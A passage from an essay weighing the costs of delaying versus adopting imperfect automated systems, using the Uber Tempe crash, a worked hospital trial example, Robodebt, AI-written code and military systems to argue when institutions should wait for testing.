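All these organisations could argue that waiting also does harm, as it clearly does on the roads. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died in crashes on American highways in 2018, that most of these deaths were directly linked to human error, and that automated vehicles and collision avoidance could prevent many of them. If self-driving cars eventually prevented a tenth of these roughly 100 deaths a day, each day's delay in introducing the cars everywhere would result in about ten more deaths.

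The Tempe crash illustrates the harm of leaving a useful system unused. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which was already on sale and would probably have saved the pedestrian. A committee that rejects a tool because it sometimes fails should ask how often people fail without it.

Whether an adopter should wait depends a good deal on what it will learn by waiting. Suppose a hospital thinks a tool has an 80% chance of working well on its patients. If the tool works, it saves two lives a month, and if it doesn't, it causes six deaths a month. Using it immediately would save 0.4 lives a month on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6), so rejecting it permanently would be a mistake.

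But suppose a silent trial would show within one month whether the tool was faulty, while staff using it would need three months to notice a fault. After three months, a hospital that ran the trial first would have saved 3.2 lives on average, compared with 1.2 for one that started at once. If the trial took six months and staff could spot a fault in one month, starting at once would save 8.4 lives over the six months, while waiting for the trial would save none. So a hospital should wait if testing reveals faults quickly, and start carefully if a long delay would teach it little more than supervised use would.

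Going ahead despite a stop requires decent evidence that the tool does better than current practice, preferably from somebody who isn't selling it. Staff must be able to notice a fault and switch the tool off before it does much damage. The adopter should also check whether a narrower use would bring most of the benefit. A hospital, for example, could start with the wards where patients are most at risk. It also matters who bears the risk, because patients who may benefit from a tool have more reason to accept its faults than people who get nothing from it.

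Uber had a reasonable case for testing on public roads, but it didn't justify removing the second operator. Keeping two people in each car would have meant running fewer test cars or spending more on wages. The crash took all of Uber's test cars off public roads for nine months, which probably delayed the development of its technology far more than keeping the second operators would have.

Waiting would have cost the government money, but that didn't justify Robodebt, because a department can't weigh expected savings against a law that forbids its method. Its lawful options were to ask Parliament to change the law or to find another method.

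The software company had a stronger case for adopting AI, since its developers produced more and no serious harm was found. But falling behind a competitor mostly hurts the company itself, so it is a poor reason to make customers rely on unchecked code, especially if the code handles their money or medical records.

Armed forces have the strongest case for proceeding when their troops face an attack they can't otherwise stop. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may be worth using early even if it often misses, as long as its misses don't land on a town. Armed forces need much better evidence before using a system that chooses which people to attack, because the people it wrongly picks suffer all the harm. If commanders use the urgency of war to skip a test, they should record which test they skipped and run it as soon as they can, because the waiver can easily stay in force after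 the emergency ends.
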